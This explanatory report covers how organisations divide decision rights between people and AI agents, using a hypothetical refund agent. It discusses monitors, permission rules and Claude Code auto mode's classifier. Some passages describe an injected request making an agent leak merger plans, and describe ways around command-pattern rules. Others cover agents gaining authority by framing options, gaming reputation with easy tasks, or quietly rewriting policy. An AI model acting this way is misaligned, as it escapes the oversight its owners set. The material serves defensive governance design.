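The employee's research affects the outcome only when the manager has learned nothing, so the more the manager investigates, the less reason the employee has to do so. Giving the employee the right to decide encourages them to find out more, because the manager can no longer overrule the result. But the company then loses control when both are informed and disagree. Aghion and Tirole even find benefits in a somewhat overloaded manager, because the manager's lack of time gives staff more room for initiative.

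An approval button gives a person formal authority over an AI agent, but not necessarily real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how to present the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. The fuller approval screens in Hossain and colleagues' experiment gave volunteers more real authority in this sense, although every screen gave them the same power to refuse.

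Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise called contingent delegation, in which the employee acts without asking and the manager can reverse the decision later at some cost. The manager then steps in only when the mistake is expensive enough to justify reversing it. The retailer could do this by paying doubtful claims in store credit that it can cancel within 24 hours. An employee could then undo a $180 mistake but leave a $15 one alone.

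The argument about initiative applies only when someone has to discover the right answer. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance which acts are wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer supervision simply improves behaviour. Issuing a duplicate refund is also known in advance to be wrong. The argument probably does apply when a customer's wedding dress arrives damaged two days before the wedding, because the best response might be a repair, a rushed replacement or a refund.

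### Why a person might decide when the AI chooses better

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model by replacing the manager's research with an AI. The AI finds the answer with probability M, without effort, and then picks the option that is best for the company. The employee still has to work to find the answer and prefers a slightly different option.

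The company has to weigh the AI's better choice against the extra effort the employee makes when holding the right to decide. For a given level of employee effort, the AI should always hold that right, because who holds it matters only when both know the answer, and then the AI picks an option worth 1 while the employee picks one worth α. But the employee has more reason to work at finding the answer when they can always act on it. If the AI decides, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI has failed, which happens with probability 1 − M.

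Some numbers show how this can favour the employee. Let α be 0.9, so the two sides nearly agree, and let the AI's choice be worth half as much to the employee as the employee's own favourite. Using one of the paper's cost functions, in which each extra bit of certainty takes more effort than the last, the model gives these results:

| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Chance that the employee finds out, if the AI decides | Chance that the employee finds out, if the employee decides | Value to the company if the AI decides | Value to the company if the employee decides |
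|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | – | 100% | – | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 5% | 53% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the company does better to leave the decision with the employee, who is then three times as likely to know the answer. It would do better still without the AI, because the employee would then investigate every case thoroughly. In this example, the AI should make the decision only when its success rate exceeds 87.5%, and the company gains from having the AI only once that rate reaches about 89%.

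A better AI can lead employees to put in less effort, so a company may gain by investing less in its AI's reliability. Going from no AI to one that works half the time can lower the value to the company, whether the employee or the AI decides. Athey and colleagues find that a better AI always helps if the employee's goals are far enough from the company's, or if the employee's effort doesn't respond much to the AI's quality. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, deliberately biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them.

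The table shows only the value to the company and doesn't account for the employee's extra effort. If the company relied on a deliberately poor AI to make the employee work harder, the employee might soon leave.

### Do these assumptions fit capable agents?

The assumption about effort has some experimental support. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and performed worse than those with the weaker AI. In an online fact-checking experiment for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident.

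Agarwal and colleagues, however, propose dividing the cases instead of weakening the AI. They calculate that the best policy automates cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. One reason is that participants gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. This is the opposite of automation bias, so a retailer shouldn't assume that its reviewers will err in one direction.

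The example also assumes, implausibly, that the employee can always find the right answer with enough effort. Suppose instead that even full effort succeeds only half the time. Removing the 80% AI would then reduce the value to 0.45, while keeping it would give 0.85 if the employee decides and still give 0.84 if the AI does. There is no longer a reason to prefer a less reliable AI, because every improvement now helps, but leaving the final decision to the employee is still slightly better. The retailer's reviewers are in a similar position, since they have only two or three minutes for each claim.

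The basic model also makes the AI look safer than it is by assuming that it gives no answer when it hasn't found the best option. A real agent may give a convincing wrong answer instead. If the 80% AI acted on a worthless answer every time it failed, giving it the decision would be worth 0.80 instead of 0.84, and harmful answers would lower the figure further. The model also assumes that a successful AI picks what the company really wants. An agent told to keep refund costs down might do so by refusing honest customers.

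The employee may also have no motive to investigate. In the model, people investigate because they care which option is chosen. A reviewer on an hourly wage who has no preference between paying and refusing gains nothing by learning more, even with a formal right to decide. The argument for human authority is stronger for an experienced employee who deals with the customer afterwards and will hear about a bad decision.

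Under the model, the agent should therefore decide routine refunds, where the rules are clear and it rarely fails, while the employee may be the better choice for the damaged wedding dress. The whole department doesn't need one answer, because Athey and colleagues allow decision rights to depend on conditions that everyone can observe. But there is little direct evidence on how to divide these decisions. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on people and technology at work and found only 14 that dealt directly with who should hold decision authority.

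### Authority that changes with evidence

A retailer can't know the agent's success rate on its first day, and the rate may change when the model or the customers do. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting the AI's authority as evidence arrives. Authority here is a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established process that it has tested separately:

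action = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × established recommendation

If the agent suggests a $40 goodwill payment, the standard policy gives $20 and the agent's weight, w, is 0.25, the customer gets $25. A yes-or-no decision can't be averaged this way, so the retailer would have to use the weight differently, for example to set a spending limit or the share of cases the agent decides alone.

The weight depends on the probability the system assigns to each hidden condition, such as normal trading or an organised fraud. The system first adjusts these probabilities for how the conditions tend to change over time. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to increase the probability of the conditions that fit the latest evidence. A separate record tracks how reliable the AI's evidence has been.

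Dixon combines these beliefs into a warning measure called Belief-at-Risk. It multiplies the uncertainty of the current belief, from 0 to 1, by one plus a measure of how far the belief has just moved, and then by the expected loss. Suppose an organised fraud would cost the retailer $1,000 an hour. If the retailer has steadily put the chance of one at 5%, the measure is 0.29 × 1 × $50, or about 14. If new evidence raises that estimate to 20%, the measure becomes 0.72 × 1.14 × $200, or about 165.

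The system then chooses the weight with the best expected results over time, after subtracting penalties for risk, for departing from the established process and for intervening. The penalty for Belief-at-Risk grows with w, so a higher Belief-at-Risk shifts authority back towards the established process. A cautious organisation can increase that penalty without changing the AI.

Belief-at-Risk has the odd weakness that it falls to zero if the retailer becomes certain that a fraud is under way, since no uncertainty remains. The retailer would then have to rely on the other penalties. A better feature is that an agent can't gain authority just by reporting that it is 99% sure, because its stated confidence has no effect unless it changes the evidence, the recommendation or the reliability record.

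Dixon tested the method on simulated financial markets, with 500 runs for each type of AI. The table shows the investments' average annual growth and their largest fall in value from a peak.

| Type of AI | Growth, established process alone | Growth, AI alone | Growth, adjusted authority | Largest fall, AI alone | Largest fall, adjusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad throughout | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
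| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

Adjusting authority helped most with the fragile AI, where it cut the largest fall by almost two-thirds. With the perfect AI, caution lowered annual growth by nearly three percentage points. The company would have done better to ignore the consistently bad AI. In a separate comparison of six policies, Dixon's method came first with fragile, improving and high-quality AI, but a simpler rule that quickly pulled decisions back towards the established process narrowly won when the AI was always poor. The comparison scored every policy on a governance measure much like the one Dixon's method is designed to maximise, which probably favoured that method.

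The results were less encouraging in a replay of real market data. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the AI's authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the return for each unit of risk fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The method gave more weight to better evidence without producing better decisions. It would also have much less feedback to learn from in a refund department, because markets provide a result every day, while a retailer may never learn that it paid a false claim.

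### When a good record misleads

If auditors check 5,000 of the agent's refunds and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.06%. This follows from a standard result, used by Lonkar, that the upper limit after n independent checks without an error is about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer would need about 2,995 clean checks. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs 352 clean checks to justify no longer checking.

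Suppose that only ten of the 5,000 refunds were for custom-made goods, which the normal returns policy doesn't cover. If checks find no errors in those ten, that is still consistent with an error rate of up to 26% on such goods. The other 4,990 refunds add little evidence, because the agent may handle them by a rule that fails on custom-made goods. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, found that AI help improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. If all ten refunds were for one faulty batch of engraved watches, the ten checks are closer to a single test.

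The retailer can account for this uncertainty by using the highest plausible error rate for each type of refund in the cost rule. With a $1 review that catches 60% of errors, the threshold is about $2,800 for ordinary refunds and about $6 for custom-made goods. The agent can therefore decide ordinary refunds alone, while a person reviews practically all refunds for custom-made goods. This approach is deliberately cautious, but Lijo's model suggests that too much caution wastes less time than too little. With the inputs given earlier, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times better than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task, while one who thinks it is ten times worse loses about seven.

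Organisations that end routine review still need some checks. Papadakis, who analysed Deming's criterion in several factories, stresses that the criterion assumes continuous monitoring to show that the process hasn't changed. In some of those factories, the process never became reliable enough for the factory to stop inspecting every item.

The retailer should also choose which refunds it audits. To show that the agent's error rate on custom-made goods is below 1%, the retailer needs to check 299 of these refunds and find no errors. If one paid refund in 500 is for custom-made goods, a random sample of 20 refunds an hour would take more than ten months to include that many. Checking every refund for custom-made goods would reach 299 in 19 days.

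## How do organisations write decision rights down?

The retailer now has different rules for ordinary refunds, custom-made goods and unusual complaints. Someone has to write these rules in a form that staff can look up and software can enforce. Nobody can write a separate rule for every case, so it makes sense to start by sorting decisions into kinds.

### Four kinds of decision

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (June 2026), a briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the data leave the answer. Risk is how much damage a wrong answer would do and how hard that damage would be to reverse.

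The briefing also splits each decision into three activities and assigns rights for each separately. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting means gathering information, weighing the options and carrying one out. Learning means monitoring the results, answering for them and updating the system.

| Kind of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns |
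|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People, in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People, who set the risk tolerance and guardrails | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the AI |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people who use the AI |
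| Strategic | High | High | An executive sponsor | People, with support from AI | An executive sponsor |

The split is useful because an agent can take over framing without anyone agreeing to it. Suppose the refund agent updates its own rules from customer ratings. It finds that customers give higher ratings when they don't have to send the goods back, so it stops requiring returns. The agent has then changed the returns policy, even though every payment is still below $200.

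The matrix is harder to apply to decisions that an agent repeats thousands of times. A single $40 refund looks routine, but the small leak described earlier consisted of such refunds and cost $28,800 a day. The retailer should therefore classify the agent's refund rule as consequential, even though each payment is routine. The matrix also has no cut-off between low and high risk, but the review-threshold formula can supply one for financial losses.

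### One New Zealand

The briefing's main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents running in early 2026. It gives every agent a named business owner before deployment. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader working within the AI and data team developed it and looked after it day to day. Business units define each use of AI, and a central team owns the data, architecture and delivery.

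The company routinely chooses which customers should receive a marketing campaign. An agent turns marketers' requests into database queries, which has cut the time needed by 60%. Marketing staff still review the customer lists before a campaign starts, although they may give the agent more freedom as their confidence in it grows.

In customer service, AI agents resolve more than 60% of the questions that customers ask in one company's app, and they can take actions such as upgrading a customer's plan. The company's leaders set one absolute rule, that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and the company uses this rule to decide which interactions to automate and which need a person. It also introduces each agent to a small group first and checks the results before expanding.

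As with the refund audits, a small trial without mistakes can't show that an agent will never get a price wrong, and a human reviewer can't guarantee it either. The rule is easier to keep if the billing system inserts prices and the agent can't write them. MIT CISR doesn't explain how One New Zealand enforces the rule or how often the company has broken it.

The company's decisions also move between categories, so a written classification can become out of date. Its marketing teams began by asking agents for ideas and content, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR treats this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. In the network, 15 agents analyse data to help people balance power use against cost and reliability, but the company has been gradually automating more of that process.

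The matrix draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. Many of the interviewees run their companies' AI or data programmes, so they have reason to describe those programmes favourably. One New Zealand also approved some of the material about itself. The interviews can show how executives think about dividing decisions, but not whether the matrix reduces mistakes, because the briefing gives no error rates and doesn't compare companies that use the matrix with companies that don't. The briefing predicts that companies that divide decisions well will move faster and reduce risk.

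### Who does what, and where the agent must stop

Singapore's framework, published by IMDA, is more specific about jobs and illustrates how an organisation might divide responsibility among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalation. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the rules, attend training and report faults. If an outside company supplies the agent, the contract should cover matters such as security and performance. An organisation that can't see enough of what a supplier's agent does should consider giving the agent less to do.

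IMDA also recommends requiring human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users have chosen to reserve for themselves

IMDA counts payments as irreversible. If the retailer took that literally, people would have to approve all 330 refunds an hour. But IMDA's scale of human involvement includes the option of requiring approval only above a set amount, so the retailer can choose a threshold and add triggers for unusual cases, such as a customer's fifth claim in a month.

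The written rule also has to cover what happens when nobody is available to approve an action. IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default, and do the same when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. For a refund, the retailer should tell the customer that the claim is waiting for a person to approve it. Otherwise an honest customer may take the delay as a refusal and give up.

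Two of IMDA's case studies show different ways to write such limits. Bank of Singapore, the private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to read documents such as tax filings and dividend statements, then draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow calls it. None can decide whether to accept a customer or lend money. People review the agents' assessments and approve the final memo.

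In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank's reviewers keep formal authority, but the agents may still gain some real authority. If a draft leaves out a suspicious property sale, a reviewer who reads only the draft won't know to ask about it. The review of the underlying documents is therefore probably more valuable than the final signature.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different permissions for different types of action. It can read files freely. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. This is strange because a command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates with a monitor that can request fresh approval when an approved command looks suspicious. For example, a developer may approve a command that fetches documentation, and a later version of it may also write an unexpected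 file. Neither case study reports how many mistakes got through.

### Ability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil propose rating what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. Their capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. The permission scale also has five levels.

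| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when called | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Recommend, but not act | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out a workflow, if a person approves its actions, they are reversible or there is a way to limit the damage | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, including through irreversible actions | Set the goal and constraints, and handle exceptions |
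| A5 | Run operations within a policy | Set the policy |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can have. An agent rated C4, for example, can have at most permission level A4. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it isn't, consider a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

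The paper describes two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed, each one level below its maximum. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its specialised agents are each at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because together they can work out a plan from a general goal. Rating the agents separately would have missed this. The company allows the system only A3 because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. People can check its work against the original data and reverse its repairs.

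The second system helps oil-field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 written reports a year. It is capable of C3 but is limited to A2, where it may only give advice. Its conclusions are hard to verify, and nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

Keeping an agent at A2 works only if people notice bad advice. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often missed it, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that advice can make people's decisions worse. Zheng and colleagues give no figures for incidents or errors to support their claim that the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness. The deployments show only how the company chose the levels. The most important step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, also relies on a questionnaire the company already had.

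People can also disagree about which level an agent belongs at. The refund agent could be at A3 because the spending breaker limits the damage it can do, or at A4 because nobody approves its payments and the retailer may never get the money back. The exact limits on the agent matter more to the retailer than which level it is given.

Giving agents more autonomy doesn't always improve results. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated beer supply chain, where each company orders from the next one up. More autonomy helped the companies further up the chain and hurt those closer to the customer. Overall, autonomy was only weakly related to costs.

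### Who controls the agent's settings

Suppose an engineer changes the refund agent's instructions from "refuse if in doubt" to "pay if in doubt". If the agent had been refusing 60 doubtful $40 claims an hour, it now pays out another $2,400 an hour, which is too little to trip the spending breaker. The engineer has made a decision worth $57,600 a day without anyone raising the agent's limit.

Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that organisations should treat this kind of configuration as a form of authority. They should therefore record who writes an agent's objective, who sets the limits on its actions and who controls the records it consults to check whether it may act. Shariff says the technology department shouldn't oversee these choices alone, and recommends an independent check by, for example, a board risk committee, internal auditors or an outside firm.

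IMDA suggests lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and full review for a new model or a change in autonomy. The engineer's four-word edit, "Pay if in doubt", could pass as a minor change, but it belongs with the major ones. The retailer could instead classify changes by their effect. Before accepting a new instruction, it could rerun last month's claims through the agent, with payments switched off, and count how many decisions change.

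Shariff also worries that written authority may not match what people do. In an invented example, a consumer goods company requires its regional commercial director to approve discounts above 10%. Sales staff still take difficult cases to the previous director, whom they trust, and the software may still list that person as the approver. Sales and finance may also calculate the 10% from different prices. An agent set up from the written policy would follow a process the staff have stopped using. Setting it up to copy the staff's habits would be no better, because that would give authority to someone who officially has none.

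Shariff proposes finding such gaps by comparing recorded approvals with emails that show who really decided, mapping who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff. These methods would produce a score for each kind of decision. Before anyone uses the score, the business unit must confirm that the policy is current, engineers must confirm that the records are complete, and a compliance, audit or risk officer must confirm that the intended use is proportionate.

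Shariff hasn't tested the method, and mapping employees' communications raises privacy problems. But the retailer could use the idea without calculating a score, by having a manager take 50 large refunds and check whether the person named in the system made each decision.

### When an agent delegates

Agents can also pass work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), argues that delegation divides up a task and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. These are, roughly, the right to act, the duty to do the work and the obligation to answer for the result.

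Suppose the refund agent sends a photograph to another company's agent to check whether it shows the right shoes, and that agent passes the task to a third. The third agent gets it wrong, and the retailer has no contract with that agent's operator. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, each agent is accountable to the one that gave it the work, including for anything it passed on. The retailer would hold the second agent liable, and the second agent would seek compensation from the third.

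In a long chain, it may still be hard to find out who was at fault. The paper therefore proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. But an agent has no money to pay compensation, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability on its behalf. IMDA says more clearly that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do.

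Much of the paper is about open markets in which agents bid for work, and its authors haven't tested the framework they propose. Two of its ideas would still help the retailer. One is to delegate a task only when someone can check the result, and otherwise to divide it into smaller tasks until they can. The other is to give each agent in the chain only the access it needs. The photograph checker only needs to see one picture, so it shouldn't be able to access the customer's account or send money.

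The proposals from ExxonMobil, Shariff and Google DeepMind deal with different problems, so the retailer could use all three. In the photograph example, ExxonMobil's levels would let the checker advise but not approve a refund. Shariff's audit should catch an engineer who had told the refund agent to treat that advice as final. Google DeepMind's rules would determine which company is responsible for a wrong match.

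They differ more on how authority should change. At ExxonMobil, people decide when to raise or lower an agent's level. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent's reputation affect its authority, so that trusted agents work with little supervision but lose access automatically if their scores fall suddenly. Automatic loss of access seems sensible because it works at any hour. Granting authority automatically is riskier because, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Whoever controls the reputation score would also have the kind of authority that Shariff wants organisations to audit.

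### From a sentence to a permission

A written right doesn't restrict an agent until software enforces it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives an example very similar to the retailer's. A manager writes in ordinary English that the user "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500. The software converts the sentence into a formal rule that names the user, the action and the condition on the amount. AWS's system forbids any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, so the retailer could stop every refund by adding one emergency rule, without editing the others. These checks are system-level because they run outside the agent's own code.

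Someone still has to compare the formal rule with what the manager meant. If the retailer writes "less than $200", the software will reject a refund of exactly $200, which the policy allows. The rule also has to specify whether the $200 includes the delivery charge.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper from Huawei, sets out a wider range of limits that software could enforce. Giving an agent all of a person's permissions is rarely wise. The head of customer service, for example, may be able to read staff records that the refund agent has no reason to see. An organisation can instead restrict the delegation in one or more ways.

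| Limit | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | It may refund orders from the online shop, but not from the physical shops |
| Condition | It may pay only while the warehouse records are available |
| Time | Its authority ends after 30 days unless its owner renews it |
| Depth | It may pass a photograph to one other agent, which may not pass it on |
| Approval by n of m people | Two of three named managers must agree before it receives a higher limit |

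In Ibrahim and Li's system, an agent can use a resource only if it has an active session in the area that the resource belongs to and an unbroken chain of delegation from a person who has permission to use the resource. If that person's delegation expires or they lose the permission themselves, the agent loses its access, so forgotten agents can't keep old powers. The retailer must therefore arrange a new delegation before the head of customer service leaves, or refunds will stop on their last day.

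The depth limit is the number of times agents can pass authority on. A depth of zero forbids this, which is close to IMDA's general advice that an agent's authority should be non-transferable. The retailer needs a depth of one for the photograph checker. It should combine this with a narrow scope, because a depth limit alone would let the refund agent hand over all its powers in a single step.

Approval by several people reduces the effect of one person's mistake. Suppose three managers each wrongly approve a bad proposal 20% of the time and correctly approve a good one 90% of the time. If they judge independently, the different rules give these results:

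| Rule | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One manager decides | 20% | 90% |
| Two managers must both agree | 4% | 81% |
| Two of three managers must agree | 10.4% | 97.2% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single manager on both counts, and it still works when one manager is on holiday. The advantage disappears if the second manager signs whatever the first has signed. Ibrahim and Li's design checks for the required approvals before it records a delegation, so it suits occasional decisions, such as raising the agent's limit, better than individual refunds.

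Ibrahim and Li prove that their method preserves people's existing permissions and gives agents access only when they pass both tests. They also measure its speed on artificial data. Their proofs can't show that the organisation chose sensible limits.

### Decision rights for the refund agent

The table below brings these rules together for the retailer. It applies once the agent has passed the audit of 5,000 ordinary refunds described earlier. Without that evidence, a person would have to review many of the payments in the first row. The "panel" consists of the heads of customer service, finance and risk, and any two of them can act.

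The head of customer service is still the accountable owner but can't raise the agent's limit alone, because generous refunds reduce complaints to customer service while finance bears the cost. One reviewer can stop all refunds, but two members of the panel are needed to restart them. Internal auditors are told about changes but don't approve them, because they would then have to audit their own decisions.

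| Decision | Who decides | Who may block it | Who hears about it | Who may change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an ordinary refund of up to $200 | Agent | Payment system, gate or spending breaker | Customer; a reviewer sees a random sample | Panel |
| Refuse an ordinary refund | Agent | A reviewer, if the customer appeals or the case is in the random sample | Customer, with the name of a person to contact | Panel |
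| Pay a refund above $200 or for custom-made goods | Reviewer | Gate; a second reviewer if the amount is above $1,000 | Customer; head of customer service, in a weekly summary | Panel |
| Settle an unusual complaint, such as the damaged wedding dress | Experienced employee | Shift manager, if the cost is above $500 | Customer; head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| Ask another agent to check a photograph | Agent | Access software, which shares one photograph and forbids passing it on | Reviewer, through the case record | Panel, with the head of security |
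| Stop all refunds | Any reviewer, or the spending breaker | Nobody | Panel and engineers immediately; customers whose refunds are waiting | Panel |
| Restart refunds | Panel | Head of security, if an attack may still be under way | Reviewers; internal auditors | Board risk committee |
| Change the agent's instructions, model or tools | Head of customer service, on a proposal from the product team | Head of risk or head of security | Reviewers; internal auditors | Board risk committee |
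| Raise the $200 limit | Panel | Board risk committee | Reviewers; internal auditors | Board risk committee |

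## What can an automated gate check before an action runs?

The retailer's payment system and gate can now block refunds, but the retailer still has to decide how they will identify which ones to block. Besides the agent's prompt (its written instructions), the retailer can use built-in controls, which IMDA prefers. These can be structural limits, which make an action impossible, or fixed rules, which test each action against a preset condition.

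| Control | Example for the refund agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structural limit | The agent has no tool for changing a customer's bank details | Someone gives the agent another tool that can do the same thing |
| Fixed rule | The payment system rejects any refund above $200 | The harmful action is outside the rule, such as six improper refunds of $150 |
| Instruction in the prompt | "Don't refund customers who are abusing the returns policy" | The agent misjudges the customer or overlooks the instruction |

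A structural limit is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on what the agent decides. Terminal 3's payroll agent, for example, never receives employees' salaries or bank details. Secure hardware does the calculations and gives the agent only reference numbers and the reasons for any problems, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing a salary. But a structural limit doesn't allow exceptions, so a refund agent that can pay only the original card can't help a customer whose card has expired.

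A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same action, but it tests only what its author thought to specify. In Claude Code, a user can require approval for any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code. According to Anthropic, the rule misses the same upload if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push". Similarly, the retailer's refund rule could miss store credit.

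An instruction in the prompt can cover every version of an action because the agent works from the instruction's meaning, but nothing forces the agent to follow it, and it can be lost in a long conversation. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that Claude Code can remove a message such as "don't push" when it condenses a long conversation to save space, and recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

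*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an attacker planted a request for secret merger plans in material that an agent read. When the only safeguard was a prompt telling the agent not to leak secrets, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. When software outside the agent blocked any external email influenced by both untrusted and secret material, it sent them in none. Five trials of one attack can't show how often prompts fail, but the fixed rule worked even though the agent didn't recognise the attack.

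Most written rules are hard to convert into fixed ones, however. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that only about 4% to 16% of their security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. The built-in controls can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but they can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't read what the agent is about to save. Some teams may enforce such rules with their own software, which the study didn't examine. The alternative to a fixed rule is a check that uses an AI model to interpret each action.

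### Auto mode's three tiers

The classifier that outperformed Anthropic's 1,053 testers is a check of this kind. It is part of auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of the launch, described the mode as an alternative to the setting that skips all permission checks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers that limit the classifier's review to actions that could do real damage. The last column of the table applies the same idea to refunds.

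| Tier | Action in Claude Code | What happens | Possible equivalent for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading or searching files, or anything covered by the user's own rules | A fixed rule decides immediately | Looking up an order |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | The edit goes ahead, because the user can review and reverse it later | Adding a note to the order |
| 3 | Everything else, such as running commands or contacting websites | The classifier decides | Sending money |

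In the first tier, auto mode keeps a user's narrow permissions, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code, but suspends blanket permission to run commands or programs in languages such as Python. Many users had given Claude Code these broad permissions, which would have let the most dangerous actions bypass the classifier.

The second tier has a possible loophole, since an agent could write a harmful program inside the project without review and then run it. Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier to judge what a command would do. If the agent runs a program it has just written, the classifier has to consider the program's contents as well as the command that starts it.

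In the third tier, the classifier first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and has instructions to block if in doubt. The action runs if the classifier clears it; otherwise, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. This saves time and money because most actions need only the quick check.

The classifier checks each action against more than 20 default rules that prohibit things like destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and bypassing review. It then considers any exceptions and whether the user authorised the action, though a few rules apply whatever the user says. A vague request doesn't count as authorisation. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history, but a direct request to do so usually does.

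### What the classifier reads

Anthropic's classifier receives mainly what the user wrote and the action the agent is trying to take. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because the classifier might accept them, for example a claim that a file is safe to delete because the user implicitly agreed earlier. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could hide instructions there.

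Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it was also given the agent's explanations and results, it did worse on real cases in which Claude had gone too far. When it was given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't always determine where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier some facts directly from the system. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier.

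The retailer can copy the decision in Claude Code's auto mode to ignore the agent's explanations, but it can't treat customers' messages as auto mode treats its user's. A Claude Code user is usually giving instructions about their own project, while a refund customer is asking for someone else's money and may be lying. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker for customer-service agents that, unlike auto mode, is told to rely only on facts the company's systems have confirmed. If a customer writes that the warehouse has received the shoes, the gate should look for the warehouse scan.

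A payment is also easier to check than a command, because the request includes the amount and the recipient. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another the same command deletes the source code and the project's history. A gate that checks only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases.

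### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and instructions to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt and doesn't end the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

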